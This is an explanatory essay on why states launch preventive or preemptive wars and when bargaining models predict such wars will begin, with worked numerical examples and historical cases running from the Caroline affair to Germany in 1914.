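# Why a state might attack before war is imminent, and when models of great-power conflict expect it to

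## Preventive and preemptive attack, and why rational states might choose either

A state attacks preemptively to gain the advantage of moving first when it believes an enemy is about to attack. It attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no enemy attack is imminent. Lawyers and political scientists both use imminence to distinguish the two. Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the textbook case of preemption, though a contested one. Its bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive.

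A government that preempts thinks war is coming within days or weeks whatever it does, so it only has to decide whether to strike first. A government considering preventive attack could stay at peace tomorrow, and probably next year as well. It worries about a power shift, a change over time in what each side could expect to win by fighting, and has to choose between fighting at the current odds and accepting the odds it will face later. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that power is the main issue on this path to war and the particular quarrel between the two states is secondary.

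People often use "preemptive" to describe attacks made when no war is imminent, but those attacks are preventive. Much of the writing on artificial intelligence also confuses the two. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, sees a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" as one state nears superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other states would attack to stop the leader from getting the technology because they fear what it could do with it. That war would be preventive, even if nobody was about to attack them. The distinction matters because the law permits some preemptive attacks but almost no preventive ones.

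### The legal test of imminence

The classic statement of the test came out of a dispute over a steamboat, the *Caroline*. In 1837 American sympathisers used it to supply rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, who held Navy Island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militiamen crossed the border, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American died in the raid, which Britain called self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in a note of 24 April 1841 that Britain would have to show much more than that the boat was hostile. *The Law of the Day*, a chapter of Craig Forcese's book on the affair, divides his test into necessity ("overwhelming, leaving no choice of means"), proportionality ("nothing unreasonable or excessive") and imminence ("no moment for deliberation"). Earlier writers on defensive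 war had often allowed states much more freedom to act.

It is doubtful that the raid on the Caroline met Webster's test. *The Merits of the Case*, another chapter of the book, cites a historian who thought it "hardly met the requirements". The English lawyer Robert Phillimore had taken the opposite view in 1842, arguing that the rebels fired on the British frontier day and night and that the Caroline supplied them with food and arms. The Nuremberg Tribunal borrowed Webster's wording after the Second World War to judge Germany's invasion of Norway and Denmark, and lawyers commonly treat it as part of customary international law.

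Article 51 of the 1945 UN Charter preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state has no right to use force until the attack has begun. On a looser one, "inherent" refers to the right that states already had in 1945, including Webster's narrow allowance for an imminent attack. Neither reading permits a preventive attack. Even so, governments have invoked the article far more often in recent years than they used to, according to the Better World Campaign, an advocacy group.

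The US government made the most open attempt to widen the test in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, a year after the 11 September attacks. The strategy's fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, grants that lawyers had usually looked for a "visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces" before calling a threat imminent. Terrorists and "rogue states" would not give such warning, so the administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies' capabilities and aims. A passage quoted in Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* goes further, making a case for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". That seems to leave little of the imminence requirement, since an attack with no known date leaves plenty of time for deliberation. Within three months, O'Hanlon and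 Rice (2002) made the same complaint in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, arguing that the administration had kept the word "preemption" but stretched it to cover preventive war. The formal doctrine was newer than the practice; as Brookings points out, the United States had used preventive force, and Americans had argued about it, before then.

### Why war is a puzzle

A legal test settles when a state may strike, but not why striking would ever be worth it. That question is harder than it looks because wars destroy lives and money. Whatever division of land or influence a war ends in, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to include what stopped them from making that deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examined the standard explanations and found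 that most did not include this.

In his illustration, two players divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, p be state A's chance of winning, and cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war, measured against the prize. A's expected payoff from war is p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. Any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB leaves both better off than fighting. That range is as wide as the total cost of the war, cA + cB, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

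The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely. The last assumption looks the weakest, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon answers that states can usually pay each other off, link one issue to another or even draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that agreements better than war exist even for an indivisible prize, but that neither side can bind itself to honour them.

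Fearon is left with two explanations. One is private information, meaning that each side knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split will satisfy both. Sharing what they know could resolve the disagreement, but each side gains by bluffing, and sometimes by hiding its strength. In 1904 the Japanese rated their chances against Russia higher than the Russians did. They could not correct the Russians, who would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

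The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no higher authority exists to enforce it. Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight for this reason. Powell thinks this accounts for cases that private information cannot. In the usual information models, a state that knew exactly what its rival would settle for would always concede it, however much that was, because conceding avoids the losses of war. But in 1939, British leaders became less willing to let Hitler have what he wanted as they grew surer of what it was.

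Fearon treats both preemption and prevention as commitment problems, and the arithmetic is simple. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates for any real pair of states.

### Preemption: when no deal survives the first-strike advantage

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a good sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings does not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly will not survive to retaliate.

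For states, the temptation to attack first comes from a first-strike advantage, which is the gain in a side's chance of winning from attacking first instead of being attacked first. Suppose state A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from striking first, so it will not keep a deal that gives it less. B can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from striking first. A deal would have to give them 1.1 in total to satisfy both, but there is only 1 to divide, so at least one side does better by breaking any deal they sign. In general, no deal holds if the gap between A's two chances of winning exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

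There are still deals that both sides prefer to the war they will actually get. If both attack at once and A then has a 0.55 chance of winning, A's expected payoff is 0.45 and B's is 0.35. Both would do better with a 0.55–0.45 split, but they cannot trust each other to keep it.

If the costs double to 0.2 each, the demands fall to 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 will hold, provided each side expects the other to keep it. That expectation can fail because of what the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but the householder may suspect that the burglar is about to, or that the burglar suspects the same of him. One of them may end up shooting because he thinks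 the other is afraid enough to shoot first.

It doesn't take much suspicion to make attacking rational. Under the 0.55–0.45 split, A gets 0.55 from peace and 0.5 from an unprovoked attack, so it prefers peace. But if B attacks, A gets 0.2 if it was waiting and 0.35 if it attacked at the same moment. Attacking therefore has the higher expected payoff for A once it puts the chance of an attack by B above one in four. The threshold for B is the same.

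Fearon doubts that this matters much between states. If both prefer peace, they should be able to settle the matter by talking, and he cites Powell's 1989 argument that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. He is almost as doubtful about the extreme case in which no deal can hold, because leaders in a crisis have usually lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals and so makes every other cause of war more dangerous. Some advantages to the attacker work differently. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range shrinks but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may even become less attractive to everyone.

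### Israel and Egypt, June 1967

In mid-May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, towards the Israeli border. It then sent away the UN peacekeepers there, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and on 30 May signed a defence pact with Jordan. Many in Israel expected an attack within days. The first-strike advantage was clear, since whichever air force attacked first could destroy the other on the ground. On the morning of 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's planes this way, and within six days it had taken Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Waiting would have risked losing surprise and strained Israel's economy, which could not run for long with so many workers called up as reserves.

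The evidence conflicts on whether Egypt was about to attack. American officials told Israel's foreign minister in late May that they saw no sign of it, and that Israel would win even if Egypt moved first. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff in 1967, said the following year that the first two divisions Egypt sent into Sinai were too few for an offensive and that both sides knew it. Menachem Begin, who sat in the wartime cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployments did not prove an attack was coming, and that Israel had decided to attack. But the historian Michael Oren, in *Six Days of War* (2002), describes an Egyptian plan for an offensive on 27 May, which President Nasser called off at the last moment.

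A plan that Egypt dropped nine days before the Israeli strike is good evidence of danger, but it does not show that an attack was imminent in Webster's sense on 5 June. Israel's leaders also feared dangers that would develop more slowly than an air raid. A hostile alliance was tightening around them, and Israel's threats would carry less weight if the blockade stood. Those are preventive motives, and they probably contributed a fair amount to the textbook preemptive war.

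Clear cases of preemptive war are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the interstate wars since 1816 and found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. His explanation is partly that the state that fires first looks like the aggressor, and the political harm often outweighs the military advantage.

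*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts both kinds together and gets a much larger figure, between 19 and 33 per cent of the seventy-nine major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about twenty-three wars. Comparing this with Reiter's count is rough because the two may classify wars differently, but if only about three of the twenty-three were preemptive, most were preventive. Fearon also thinks prevention is the more common motive. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war".

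### Prevention: when the best credible peace is worth less than war now

Preventive war can occur even when striking first gives no advantage. In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide a benefit every year. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. If the benefit is worth 1 a year and both states value each year's share at 0.9 times the previous year's, the whole stream of benefits is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war takes the stream from then on, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by 2.

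Suppose the declining state would win with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.3 from next year onwards. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most 1 this year, which is everything there is to divide. Next year war will be worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to the declining state, and the rising state, knowing this, will offer terms worth exactly that much. The best credible peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 1.9. Because 4 is more than 1.9, the declining state attacks.

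The rising state would gladly promise more, because its odds in a war now are poor. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to fighting. But both know that next year the rising state could get far more than half.

If the odds fall only to 0.55, the state does better to wait. War next year would still be worth 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, so peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, just above the 4 from fighting now. The payoff of 1 from this year's peace makes up for the decline. The break-even point is about 0.53.

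Under Fearon's general condition, the declining state attacks when δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², where p1 is the rising state's chance of winning this year, p2 is its chance from next year on, δ is the weight on next year and c is the declining state's cost of war. With the large fall, the left side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23 and the right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the declining state attacks. With the small fall, the left side is only 0.005, which is below 0.02, so it does not attack.

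The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept, but never expects the rival to attack it. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. On his reading, the war was meant to stop Iraq from controlling so much of the world's oil that it would have great leverage over the United States, which relied on that oil. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, even if it took Saudi Arabia first.

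The assumptions do a lot of work. Both states know the odds, the costs and each other's motives. The shift comes from outside the bargaining and on a known date. The declining state cannot commit itself to fight next year instead of giving in (if it could, its bargaining position would not collapse). And the rising state sets the terms every year, which matters more than one might guess. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, so next year it need concede only as much as the rising state could get by fighting. Give the rising state a war cost of 2 as well, and the same example comes out like this:

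| Declining state's chance of winning from next year (now 0.6) | Fighting now | Peace, if the rising state sets the terms | Peace, if the declining state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4 | 4.15 | 7.75 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 |

When the declining state sets the terms, peace holds after the fall to 0.3 and breaks down only below about 0.13. A large enough shift in power still leads to war, whichever state makes the offers. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the power shift from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, the difference between what there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by fighting. In the bottom row of the table, the shift of 4.3 exceeds the surplus of 4.

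In Powell's argument, the same condition also covers preemption. A state that keeps negotiating when it could attack gives its rival the chance to strike first. This shifts the odds of winning toward the rival, just as if the rival had used the time to arm.

The model also implies that a rising state that wants to avoid a preventive war has a reason to limit its own growth or hand over some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. He doubts that the preventive motive often starts a war by itself, and suggests that it more often makes a government more willing to take risks in a crisis that has other causes. Powell adds that even without a shift in power, a state may attack because it decides that paying for deterrence forever would be worse than trying once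 to remove the threat.

The speed of a decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.3 as before, but in six yearly steps of 0.05, with the rising state setting the terms throughout. The states now avoid war because the rising state can concede enough each year to keep the peace. The declining state gets 0.85 of the first year's prize, 0.8 of the second's, and so on down to 0.6 of the sixth's, then 0.1 a year after that.

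Bargaining over territory shows the same pattern, because land can be a source of military strength. According to Powell, Fearon later found that if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side can keep taking territory indefinitely without a war. Fighting starts over places where a small transfer makes the odds jump, such as a mountain pass or a river line. Powell thinks the jump has to be large, about 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed.

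## When standard models expect the war to begin

The best-known theories of shifting power predict war at different times. In power transition theory, war comes when a rising state has nearly caught up with the leading one or has just passed it. The political scientist Dale Copeland expects war while the leading state is still ahead but sees a steep decline coming. In Powell's 2006 model, war comes just before the first step in the shift that is too large for the rising state to compensate the declining one for, whichever state is ahead.

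### Parity, decline and who attacks

A.F.K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their theory, the strongest state builds an international order that suits it and its friends. Other states grow as they industrialise, and one that dislikes the order may become strong enough to challenge it. While the leader is far ahead, a challenger would lose, so war is unlikely. War becomes more likely near parity, when the challenger has a real chance of winning, and the challenger usually starts it. This contradicts the older idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

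Organski and Kugler measured power by national output and compared pairs of leading states from 1860 onwards. They found major wars only in periods when one state was overtaking the other. War followed in only five of these ten cases, which is a small sample. The wars tended to come after the challenger had drawn level, though Organski had expected challengers to attack before then.

It is also hard to see why the challenger would be the one to attack. A state that is still growing usually does better by waiting, because if it fights at parity it accepts even odds when it could have had good ones a decade later. The declining leader has more reason to hurry. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, asked whether the theory's revisions had predicted anything new or had only reconciled it with contrary evidence. They judged the work progressive on the whole, but saw signs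 of degeneration in how it dealt with the timing of these wars and with who starts them.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argues that the state with the strongest military starts a major war when it expects a deep and unavoidable decline. He distinguishes military power, economic power and "potential" power, such as population and territory. A state with the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival has the most to fear, because the rival can turn those resources into military power and no reform at home will make up the difference. If there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even when it is about equal to its rival, but if there are several, it needs a clear lead because it may have to fight more than one of them.

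A state that expects to decline eventually does better to wait for its peak before attacking if its army is still gaining on the others. Hitler reasoned this way, although he was planning conquest rather than a preventive war. Powell recounts that Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would be greatest in 1943–45. He meant to act by then at the latest, or sooner if a good opportunity came up. In the spring of 1939 he thought he had one, because he expected Britain to abandon Poland as it had abandoned Czechoslovakia. Powell doubts that Hitler would have forced the crisis over Poland if he had known Britain would fight. His misjudgement about Britain brought the war forward by several years.

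### Why a slow shift that ends in a jump gives a late war

The yearly bargaining model from the previous section shows when war would begin under Powell's condition. The benefit is again worth 1 a year, each state values next year's benefit at 0.9 times this year's, war costs each side 2, and the rising state sets the terms. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.01 a year for four years and then drops to 0.30 in year 6, perhaps because its rival finishes a new weapon. Both states know this from the start. The numbers are illustrative.

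| Year | Declining state's chance of winning | What fighting now is worth to it | What it must receive this year to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3.9 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 3.8 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 2.70 |
| 6 onwards | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The last column shows how much the declining state needs that year to stay at peace, which is the value of fighting now minus 0.9 times the value of fighting next year. In year 1 that is 4 − 0.9 × 3.9 = 0.49. The rising state has 1 to give, so it can easily give enough in years 1 through 4. In year 5 the declining state is about to lose most of its bargaining power, and it would need 3.6 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.7. That is nearly three times everything there is to divide, so it attacks.

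The declining state does not attack in year 1, even though it already knows that it will end up fighting and that its odds are getting worse. Neither state would gain from fighting early. The payments in years 1 to 4 exactly make up for the declining state's worse odds and the delay, so it is no worse off for waiting. The two states lose 4 in total from a war, and putting it off for a year reduces that loss by a tenth, or 0.4. The rising state gets this gain because it sets the terms. If the declining state set them, it would be 0.4 better off for each year it waited.

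Generous concessions in the early years would not prevent the war, because by year 5 the declining state has already received them and faces the same choice. A smaller shift in power would prevent it. With these numbers, the declining state would tolerate a fall from 0.56 to about 0.49, but nothing steeper. If the declining state set the terms, it would tolerate a fall to about 0.09, but any war would still begin in year 5.

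This is the main reason models so often place the war in the endgame, the last stretch before a rival's advantage becomes decisive. They assume that most of the declining state's loss comes in one step near the end, and that both sides can see it coming. They also assume that an attack in the last year works almost as well as an earlier one, and that the rising state makes waiting bearable for the declining state. Models of an AI race often include the late step without stating the other assumptions. If the large step came early in the shift, the same reasoning would put the war early too.

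Krainin (2015) shows that even a fairly slow shift in power, with no jump, can lead to war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may come only after some delay. Suppose the two states are now more patient, valuing each year at 0.99 times the one before, so that the whole stream is worth 100, and that war reduces each state's payoff by 20. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.8 now and will fall by four percentage points a year for fifteen years, to 0.2.

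Fighting now is worth 80 − 20 = 60 to the declining state. If it instead keeps the peace for all fifteen years and receives the entire benefit each year, those years are worth about 14. After that, the rising state could get 60 by fighting, so it will leave the declining state at most 40, which is worth about 34 today. The total is 48, well short of 60. Waiting a few years before fighting is also worse than fighting immediately. Each yearly step shifts only 4 from the declining state to the rising state, against a bargaining surplus of 40, so Powell's one-step condition would not predict a war. But a year's benefit is worth only 1, so the rising state cannot use it to make up for a loss of 4 year after year.

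In this example the war comes as the steep stretch begins, which is closer to Copeland's timing than to the endgame. Krainin presents the result as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, which emphasizes long-term growth. In practice, the two patterns are hard to tell apart in advance. A government that expects a sudden breakthrough has reason to wait for it, while one that expects a long and fast decline has reason to act immediately.

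### What brings the war forward

In the first table, the declining state's chance of winning stays nearly constant until the weapon arrives, but the target often gets harder to hit before then. Suppose the rival finishes moving its weapon programme under a mountain in year 3, and the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.40 that year instead of 0.58. To wait in year 2, the declining state would now need 3.9 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. It attacks in year 2, three years sooner than before, because the power shift that matters is now the move underground rather than the weapon's arrival, which is no closer.

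Waiting can also be expensive because, as Powell points out, the state must keep paying for deterrence indefinitely. Suppose the declining state has to spend an extra 0.6 a year on arms during peace but could stop once it had won a war. In year 1 it would need 0.49 + 0.6 = 1.09 to wait, which is more than the rising state can give, so it attacks immediately. President Eisenhower described this dilemma to his secretary of state in 1953. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that paying to do so indefinitely might oblige his government to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

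Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model one state that can invest in nuclear weapons and another that has imperfect intelligence about its progress. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. If the two do not reach a deal, the watching state waits until the weapons seem imminent and then attacks. This is still prevention, because no enemy attack seems imminent. Bas and Coe prove that in their model no war occurs once the weapons exist, because the watching state then concedes whatever is needed to avoid one.

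The watcher attacks only when the weapon is likely enough to arrive by next year. As before, the yearly benefit is 1 and the weight is 0.9. Suppose the watcher's chance of winning is 0.6 until the rival has the weapon and 0.3 from then on, so that fighting is worth 4 before the weapon arrives and 1 afterwards. If h is the chance that the weapon arrives by next year, another year of peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (4 × (1 − h) + 1 × h), or 4.6 − 2.7h. That exceeds 4 as long as h is below about 0.22, so the watcher can wait if the chance is one in ten but attacks if it is one in three.

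The limit depends heavily on how much the rival concedes in the meantime. If the rival hands over only half of the yearly benefit, the watcher attacks once h passes about 0.04. So with the same intelligence, a watcher whose rival concedes a lot can wait until the programme is nearly finished, while one that gains little from peace will attack much sooner.

Because the watcher relies on estimates, the rival may finish the weapon unnoticed, or the watcher may attack a programme that was nowhere near success. A crisis may also arise over progress that never happened. Contrary to earlier studies, Bas and Coe find that governments have historically tended to consider an attack as they came to think a programme was close to success, which supports the timing their model predicts. This is the most direct evidence available on timing, though it shows when governments considered attacking rather than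 when they attacked.

Policies against proliferation might therefore discourage one government from seeking nuclear weapons but encourage another. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the article, lists better intelligence, better means of attack, missile defence and sabotage among the measures that might have both effects. The calculation above suggests how sabotage could do so. If it cuts the yearly chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1, the watcher goes from attacking to waiting. A government deterred only by the fear of attack might then decide that a slow programme was safe enough to start.

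Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine the decision to arm. They point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses, rather than from economic growth. If other states could see a government arming, the threat of preventive war would deter it, and there would be peace. But if the investment may go undetected, the government is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence of arming.

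Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival built a weapon, and 20 if it attacked, which would always prevent the weapon. The rival would arm if the state never attacked, but the state would have no reason to attack if the rival never armed, so neither can settle on one course. The rival ends up arming just often enough that the state expects to lose the same amount whether it attacks or waits. This happens when the chance of arming is 0.2, since 0.2 × 100 = 20. Four out of five attacks made without evidence of arming therefore hit a rival that was not arming.

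If the attacker loses only 10 by attacking, the rival arms just one time in ten, and nine attacks in ten are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find in their fuller model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to fall on a state that is not arming. A strong state's military superiority therefore does not protect it from such mistakes and may make them more common. The declining state in the first table could wait for year 5 because it knew that year was its last good chance. If it cannot see the rival's progress, any year might be the last, so it no longer has a reason to wait, and suspicion may be enough to start the war.

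Even when a rival's progress is visible, its ability to speed up leaves the declining state less time to attack safely. If a crash programme could bring the jump in the first table forward from year 6 to year 4, the last safe year to attack becomes year 3. The rival may sincerely intend not to rush, but it has a strong reason to if it suspects that the declining state is preparing an attack. The declining state cannot rely on a promise of restraint unless it would find out about a crash programme while an attack could still stop it.

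Domestic politics can also make a war start earlier. In another of Powell's models, the government of one state expects a victory to improve its chances of staying in office. Suppose the ruling faction keeps three-quarters of whatever the state has and the faction out of power gets a quarter. The rulers have a 0.5 chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 0.9 chance if they win a war. They have a 0.8 chance of winning, and the war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake.

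War is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.504 to the rulers. Peace is worth half of whatever the state gets in a settlement, because the rulers are as likely to end up with the small share as with the large one. Even a settlement that gave their state everything would be worth only 0.5 to them, less than war. The state as a whole would be better off with any settlement worth more than 0.72. A government in this position might attack shortly before it expects to lose power, whatever stage its rival has reached.

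### Statistical tests of the preventive motive

Preventive war depends on what leaders expected, but most data sets record only what happened. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), Douglas Lemke looked for the motive in records of states' relative power and wars, and found little support for it. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson argue that a proper test must measure expected shifts in power, not just observed power. They used a statistical model to forecast how the balance of power between states would change, and used the forecasts as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. By that measure, larger expected shifts were associated with a higher risk of war.

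The second design is closer to the theory, so its result probably deserves more weight. But a forecast made from modern data may differ from what a cabinet believed at the time, and leaders have often misjudged how fast a rival was growing. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the threat of attack will also have deterred some of the most alarming build-ups, and their absence from the data would make the preventive motive look weaker than it is. Neither test provides much evidence about timing, because expected shifts could raise the risk of war whether states attack at the beginning of a shift or at the end.

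Power shifts have also passed without war, and Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that the type of government explains why. He found that authoritarian leaders of declining states had usually preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy had ever started one. Democracies had made concessions to the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on the challenger's type of government. His argument covers dominant powers facing a rising challenger, so a limited air strike such as Israel's in 1981 does not refute it. The strike does show that democracies will use force preventively when they think the operation is small enough.

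### Striking now or waiting for proof

A government worried about a suspected weapons programme often has to decide whether to strike before it knows if the threat is real. In a hypothetical example, the threat is real with probability 0.5, and a real threat causes a loss of 100 if nobody stops it. A strike adds a loss of 20 whatever happens. It works with probability 0.8 if the government strikes now, but only 0.3 if it waits for proof, because by then the rival has dispersed and protected the programme.

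Striking now loses 20 for certain. The 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance that the threat is real and the strike fails adds 10, for an expected loss of 30. Waiting for proof avoids the loss from striking if the threat turns out not to exist. If it does exist, the government loses 20 by striking and still has a 0.7 chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 90. Because the chance that the threat is real is 0.5, waiting has an expected loss of 45. Never striking has an expected loss of 50. The table shows this case and what happens when one number changes at a time.

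| Case | Strike now | Wait for proof | Never strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Late strike works with probability 0.7 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| Strike costs 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| A successful strike averts only half the loss | 50 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Threat is real with probability 0.2 | 24 | 18 | 20 |

Waiting is better than striking now if a late strike would work with probability above 0.6. This is a simpler form of the endgame argument: a government that expects to be able to destroy the programme at the last minute can avoid attacking a threat that may not exist. The argument also assumes that proof of the threat arrives in time. If it did so only half the time, the expected loss from waiting would be 47.5 with the original numbers, hardly better than doing nothing.

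A strike might cost 50 if the target could retaliate or the attack was likely to grow into a long war. It would then be best never to strike, even though a strike now would probably work. Waiting for proof would be better than never striking only if the late strike worked more than half the time. In the fourth row, an attack sets a programme back without ending it. If success averts only half the loss, striking now costs 20 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100) = 50, the same as never striking.

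The last row varies the probability that the threat is real. At 0.2, the government does best to wait for proof and strike only if proof comes. Striking now becomes the better choice once the probability reaches about 0.29, when the threat is still more likely to be imaginary than real.

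## Germany's choice of war in 1914, before Russia had rearmed

By 1914 Russia was openly enlarging its army, and the German general staff expected the expansion to be finished about 1917. Historians still disagree about how far fear of a stronger Russia explains why Germany went to war that year.

The crisis began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. A week later Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and two days later Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France on 3 August. Germany invaded Belgium the next day, which brought Britain into the war.

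### What Russian rearmament would do to the German war plan

Russia had been rebuilding its army since losing a war to Japan in 1905. The "Great Programme", which became law in the summer of 1914, was meant to enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 per cent within three years and give it much more artillery. In 1913 France and Russia had also agreed to build railways in Russian Poland, funded largely by French loans, so that Russian troops could reach the German border sooner.

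Russia's railways worried the German general staff at least as much as the extra men, because its war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Count Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief until 1906, planned to send most of the army west, beat France in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by rail before Russia was ready. By the usual estimates, the Russian army of 1917 would need about 18 days to assemble, a few days longer than Germany's. Germany would then have to divide its forces from the start, and the plan would fail.

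Germany also could not fight only Russia. The encyclopedia article *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-Online, 2021) recounts that in 1913 Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, cancelled the plan for a main deployment in the east. On 1 August 1914 a telegram from London misled Kaiser Wilhelm II into thinking that France might stay out. He told Moltke to send the whole army east, and Moltke replied that it was impossible.

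Germany therefore created part of the power shift itself. Dong Sun Lee argues, in a study of power shifts and war, that the Schlieffen plan shaped Germany's preventive motive. Germany would have lost less from faster Russian trains if it had planned to stay on the defensive. But Van Evera (1984) shows that German soldiers were convinced that attack was the best defence, and Moltke himself endorsed the principle.

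### The evidence for "better now than later"

On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser called Moltke and his admirals to the palace after hearing that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Historians call the meeting the "war council". *The “War Council” (December 1912)* contains the diary entry in which Admiral Georg von Müller recorded Moltke's view that war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would worsen because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

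Müller wrote that the meeting had "almost no results" and complained that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France, although the entry can look like a schedule for the war because a year and a half from December 1912 is June 1914. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not there. The historian Fritz Fischer, whose books of 1961 and 1969 blamed Germany for the war, claimed that Bethmann then adopted a pro-war policy and wanted to prepare the public for it. In the exchange *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg re-examined that claim by going back to Fischer's sources. He found that in the memorandum Fischer cited, Bethmann called the services' new arms proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbade any press campaign for them.

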